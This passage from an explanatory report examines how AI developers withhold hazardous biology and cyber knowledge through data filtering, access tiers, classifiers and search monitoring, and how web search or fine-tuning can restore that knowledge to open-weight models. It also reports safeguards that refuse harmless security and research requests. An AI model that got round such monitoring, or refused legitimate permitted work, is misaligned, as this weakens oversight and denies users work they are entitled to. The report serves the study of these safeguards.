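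| **Open-weight model, online** | Any page the user's tools can reach, or fine-tuning | Nothing once the user has the weights |

On a hosted model, withholding knowledge and monitoring searches support each other. A user who gets past the refusals of an ordinary model may get a full answer from its weights. With a filtered model, the same user also has to supply documents or make the model search for them, which gives the company another chance to notice. The filter is useful as long as monitoring sometimes fails, though a company with reliable monitoring would hardly need it.

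Filtering can also make it easier to give some users access to sensitive knowledge and not others. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that a company could train one model on data that leaves out the sensitive subject, then give approved users access to a database about it. Biologists could then get help with the subject without the company having to train a second model.

Withholding knowledge limits an open-weight model most when the model is offline, because the user has to know in advance what to download. But anyone who can run the model can usually connect it to a search tool, and the developer won't see what it looks up. The operators of search engines and websites might notice suspicious activity, but each would see only part of it.

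This result complicates the case for filtering. Filtering is most attractive for open-weight models, because developers have so few other safeguards for them, but nobody can control what users add to those models.

### What developers withhold now

OpenAI filtered the training data for its two open-weight gpt-oss reasoning models, released in August 2025. It paid particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge and reused filters it had built for GPT-4o. But in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI also advertises the models' ability to search the web and run code. Web search makes it easier to look up the same knowledge that OpenAI withheld from the weights.

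OpenAI tested filtering and web search together in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and let it browse the web during training. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological risk. That was reassuring about the release at the time, but the result shows little about how much the filter helped, because the researchers compared gpt-oss with other models and not with an unfiltered copy of itself. The fine-tuned model could also still be very capable, since o3 had outscored most virologists at troubleshooting.

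Other developers also reported filtering in 2025, but according to *Deep Ignorance*, none had explained how their filters worked, how much data they removed or what difference this made.

Anthropic has studied several ways of withholding knowledge but has reservations about using them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Training a second frontier model just for approved laboratories would cost too much. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues developed could avoid this cost, but Anthropic hasn't used them in any released model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

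Anthropic's work on cybersecurity suggests how hard that separation is. While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic tried to make the model worse at cyber tasks relative to its other abilities. It then avoided training the next two Opus models on such tasks at all. Even so, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 without safeguards was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests. Opus 5, released in July, was substantially better still, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5* attributes this improvement to greater general capability.

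Quartz (2026) reports how Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time, on a test of finding software flaws and then turning them into working attacks:

| | Flaws found | Working attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 |

Avoiding cyber training evidently didn't stop Opus 5 from learning to find flaws. It may have limited the model's ability to exploit them, but Mythos 5 was also somewhat more capable in general, so we can't tell from comparing the two how much of the gap came from training. Like Mythos Preview, Opus 5 may have picked up some of its skill from security writing in its pretraining data.

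Both companies now rely heavily on controlling who can use the abilities of their strongest hosted models. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the widely available form, Fable 5, passed cybersecurity and biology requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Despite the headline, Fable 5 had the knowledge, but the restrictions kept users from reaching it.

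OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release. At the end of October, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) described "trust-based access" to a model for the life sciences. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* presented alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring as the company's main protections.

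### What the restrictions cost legitimate users

These controls also stop people with good reasons to ask. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it admitted that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught harmless requests, as CyberScoop reported. The company expected this to frustrate some users. Those users still got an answer, but from Opus 4.8, a less capable model than the one they had chosen.

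Anthropic loosened the rules for Opus 5 and expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Any user can now look for flaws in human-readable source code, which defenders often need to do. The safeguards still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need, and penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. Professionals who need these abilities can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for a version with fewer restrictions.

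OpenAI has addressed the same complaint with a separate model. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its models to find serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a widely used database and an operating system kernel. Work like this protects the public, and a model that refused it would leave those flaws for others to find.

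Removing knowledge from the weights would have a different drawback. A company can adjust a classifier or approve a researcher without retraining the model, but neither step would restore knowledge the model lacks. The company would have to train the model further or supply documents, and a researcher relying on documents would lose some of the speed and breadth of a model that had learned the subject.
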